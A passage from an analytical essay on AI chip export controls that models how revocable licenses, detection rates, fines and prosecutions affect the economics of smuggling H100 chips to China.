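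At q = 10%, this is (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 8.8 periods, or 44% of the chip's useful life. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that a chip earns $50 a day, so that a full life of 1,800 days is worth $90,000 before running costs:

| Chance of discovery per period | Chance over five years | Periods run on average | Share of useful life | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
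| 1.4% | 25% | 17.5 | 88% | $79,000 |
| 5% | 64% | 12.8 | 64% | $58,000 |
| 10% | 88% | 8.8 | 44% | $40,000 |
| 20% | 99% | 4.9 | 25% | $22,000 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 2.0 | 10% | $9,000 |

The first row corresponds to Epoch AI's median guess that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of smuggling. At that rate, refusal would shorten a chip's working life by only 12%. Even that figure is optimistic, because many of the cases Epoch counts don't identify particular chips.

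The 2,400 smuggled H100s that Grunewald and Fist mention cost about $50,000 each. At that price, a buyer would still expect a profit in the first two rows, but not in the third. The buyer would break even if the chance of discovery were about 6.8% per period, or 76% over five years. Detection would have to be about three times as good as Epoch's median before refusal alone made the purchase unprofitable. License requests would generate new evidence, so detection would probably improve, but nobody has shown that it would improve that much.

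These figures treat every year of a chip's life as equally valuable. If a chip's earnings fall by 30% a year as newer chips arrive, one with a 10% chance of discovery per period still delivers 56% of its total value on average, because it is most likely to be running in the early years, when it earns the most. A military buyer may not care about the earnings.

Shorter licenses would change the average very little. With weekly licenses and the same rate of discovery, the chip would run for 42% of its life instead of 44%. But they would greatly limit a buyer who needs the chips only briefly. Under a 90-day license, the chips keep working for the full 90 days even if the issuer discovers the diversion on the first day, and 2,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time.

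Fines and prison deter the seller, but a large maximum fine deters less when few dealers pay it. Suppose a dealer makes $10 million by smuggling $100 million worth of chips, and the maximum civil penalty is $200 million. The deal loses money on average if the dealer has more than a 5% chance of paying that penalty. But if investigators detect a quarter of such deals and only one detected dealer in ten pays the maximum, the chance is 2.5% and the expected penalty is $5 million, half of the profit.

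The record so far suggests that smugglers have a low chance of being punished. Ganjei described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI chip diversion case, and it came about three years after the controls began. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in the five US prosecutions it reviewed, and not all of them have been convicted. Even twice as many defendants would amount to only one for every 17,000 or so chips that Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China. Grunewald and Fist write that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

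Prosecutions are becoming larger and more frequent. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prison may deter a dealer far more than the expected fine, because a dealer can't shift a prison sentence onto a shell company.

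Refusing licenses could still hurt a dealer whom no court can reach. A buyer who knows that chips may stop working will offer less for them or hold back part of the payment until they have run for a year. At a 10% chance of discovery per period, the buyer's expected earnings fall by $50,000 per chip, or $100 million on an order of 2,000 chips. The dealer would bear some of that loss through a lower price.
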